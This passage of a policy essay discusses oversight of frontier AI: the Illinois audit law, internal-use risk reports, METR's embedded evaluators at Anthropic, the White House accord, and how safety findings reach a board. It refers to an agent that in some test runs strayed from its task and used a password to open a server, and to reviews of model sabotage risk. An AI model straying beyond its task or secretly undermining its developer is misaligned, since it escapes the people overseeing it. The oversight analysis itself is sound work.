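Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026. It largely copies the thresholds in the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so it should apply to the same few companies. The audits start a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

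The Illinois law also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

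The auditors will examine whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. The law firm Akerman wrote that California and New York had no clear way to verify this. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also describes rules on what auditors can see and what developers must publish afterwards.

How much an audit reveals depends on how precise the framework is. If it requires staff to "escalate significant findings", a team lead can patch the password problem, decide it was not significant and pass the audit. If it requires staff to report every unexpected use of a password to the head of safety within two days, the auditor can count how often they did. Haddon-Cave's complaint about auditors who checked process rather than substance also applies here, because a company can comply fully with a poor framework.

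### A standard report for models in internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. A six-week period of internal use, like Mythos Preview's, could therefore begin and end between two summaries.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a fuller report, due whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The developer would have to argue that this use is safe. The report would cover both AI systems that misbehave on their own and insiders who misuse them. For each threat, the developer would describe the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, since harm requires all three.

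The tester's agent has the means, because it can use a password to open a server. Its behaviour in two of forty runs suggests a tendency to stray from its task, which serves as the motive. It has the opportunity as long as it works in folders that contain passwords and no alarm covers the server. Engineers may take months to change the tendency, but they could remove the passwords that afternoon. A report that separates means, motive and opportunity would show executives this option.

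Maheshwari and colleagues say the California and New York laws leave the report's contents largely to developers. The proposal would standardise them, and the report would arrive early enough for executives to change an agent's permissions. But the developer would still write the report and judge whether a model is "substantially" more capable. The report is intended first for safety teams, then for regulators and auditors, so the board would receive a copy only if the company decided to send one. Details about insider threats would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

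### Evaluators with desks at the company

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

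Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what the company removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. A tier between these two arrangements will let evaluators see more than SecureBio can and publish without approval.

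Embedded evaluators can see problems that arise long before a launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports its claim.

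Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The tester could therefore describe the two bad runs to a METR evaluator that afternoon, and the evaluator could read the logs instead of a summary. But METR's main power is to publish, and an assessment published a month after the launch would inform the public and the board too late to stop the launch.

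Clubic reports that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects the company's secrets, but a METR researcher on another project might repeat an error that the embedded team had already found.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, so any evaluator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be lenient. CNA also reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. The day before the announcement, METR called for prompt publication, openness about the limits on access, and private interviews with staff, which would help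 most when a tester is afraid of a manager.

### What had outsiders reviewed before this?

METR's earlier work for Anthropic relied more on the company's answers. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines its developer. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic supplied written responses, interviews and a completed checklist of assumptions, and METR judged where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. METR mostly did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. This method can expose a weak argument, but it would probably miss an honest mistake in an answer, such as the one Boeing's chief technical pilot made about MCAS.

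METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published the review on 8 May, more than two months after the report, according to the reference list of *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The embedded team should be faster because it doesn't have to wait for a finished document, but it had only begun work in October. Its first published assessments will be better evidence of its independence than the terms of its access.

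### Has the White House accord changed anything yet?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law.

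The structure is sensible, and resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added. It also gives the board a source besides the executives. But carrying it out had barely begun by December. On 3 December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
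|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The committee could therefore meet on the day the standards take effect, with an auditor who has been in the job for a month. It would have little to review beyond plans. A second meeting in the summer would be more useful, particularly if the auditor had by then traced a few real findings from the test log to the board.

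An auditor hired by the board committee can criticise executives more freely than one hired by the executives. According to Crowell & Moring, California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors. This may help boards find competent ones. Agreeing on shared standards could be harder. The signatories plan to meet regularly to write them, but plaintiffs have already brought antitrust cases over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

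### Two checks can fail together

A board with an internal team, an outside auditor and embedded evaluators may still have only one source of information. Suppose a company has two channels for reporting safety problems, and each misses 30% of them. If the channels are independent, both will miss only 9% of problems (0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose everything from both channels passes through one executive, who blocks 20% of the problems, whichever channel they come through. The channels pick up 91% of problems and the executive lets through 80% of those, so the board hears about 73% and misses 27%. The second channel has done much less than it seemed to. Some repairs work better than others:

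| Arrangement | Problems the board misses |
|---|---|
| Both channels pass through the executive | 27% |
| The company adds a third channel, which also misses 30% and passes through the executive | 22% |
| The company keeps two channels, and the executive blocks 10% instead of 20% | 18% |
| One of the two channels bypasses the executive | 13% |
| Both channels bypass the executive | 9% |

As long as every channel passes through that executive, the board will miss at least 20% of problems, however many channels the company adds. Letting one existing channel bypass the executive helps more than building a new one.

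These percentages are invented, and a real executive would not block reports at random. An executive has the most reason to hold back reports that threaten a launch, so an even larger share of the most important problems could fail to reach senior leaders.

Checkers who don't share a gatekeeper can still rely on the same source of information. If an agent's actions never entered Anthropic's logs, both the company's own staff and METR's embedded team could miss them. Under the accord, an outside auditor who works mainly from the internal team's files would give the board committee the same information as that team. Three organisations approved the Nimrod's safety case in much the same way. A director can test for this by asking each checker what it examined that the others did not.

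### One finding, two designs

Suppose the tester writes up the agent's two bad runs on a Monday, a week before the launch. In one company the safety team works under the head of research. In the other, the head of safety reports directly to a board committee that can delay a launch. Both companies are invented and have good rules. Each recipient must record the same things and reply within a day, but they pass the finding to different people:

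| Recipient | Must record | Must answer | Passes on, with safety under research | Passes on, with a line to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | The tester's own words, the logs and the time they arrived | The tester | The full report, to the head of research | The full report, to the board committee, the chief executive and the head of research at once |
| Head of research | Whether to fix, delay or accept the risk, and why | The head of safety and the tester | The report, the recommendation and any objection, to the chief executive | A technical reply, to everyone who has the report |
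| Chief executive | The decision on the launch and who disagreed | Both heads | The whole file, to the board committee | The decision and the reasons, to the board committee |
| Board committee | When the file arrived and what the directors asked | The chief executive and the head of safety | Its answer, to the tester through the head of safety | Its answer, to the tester through the head of safety |

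The first company will probably fix the problem sooner if its head of research agrees that it is serious. The head of research can assign engineers to it on Tuesday and have the passwords out of the folder by Wednesday, without explaining anything to a director. If the head of research disagrees, the finding has to pass through two more people. If each step takes a day, the committee gets the file on Thursday, leaving one working day before the weekend. If the head of research and the chief executive each block 20% of the findings that reach them, the committee never hears about 36% of them (1 − 0.8²).

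In the second company, the committee gets the report on Monday evening and has four more working days to act. But its members have other jobs and may not understand it. They may start arranging a delay on Tuesday morning, then learn from the head of research that the server was a dummy. The company therefore has to pay for a technical adviser who doesn't work for the head of research, and the committee has to wait for the technical reply unless the danger is immediate. A minor fault that two engineers could have settled in an afternoon may take up three days of senior people's time.

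The designs also affect what the safety team knows. Safety staff who work under the head of research hear about a new agent before its permissions are settled. A separate safety team can object more freely, but researchers may come to see its members as inspectors and stop mentioning half-formed worries to them. The team could then learn about the agent's permissions only when testing begins.

Each company can borrow from the other. The second could seat safety staff among the researchers while the board committee sets the head of safety's pay. The first could let the head of safety send any file to the committee without asking permission, bypassing the executive. The head of safety may not use that right if doing so always looks like rebellion. A short monthly letter to the committee, like the ones Rickover's captains had to write, would make the contact routine.

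Neither design helps if the head of safety does not pass the report on, so the tester also needs the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, with someone assigned to read it daily. In both companies, the tester should see the file before the committee answers, because only the tester can say whether it still describes what happened in the two runs.
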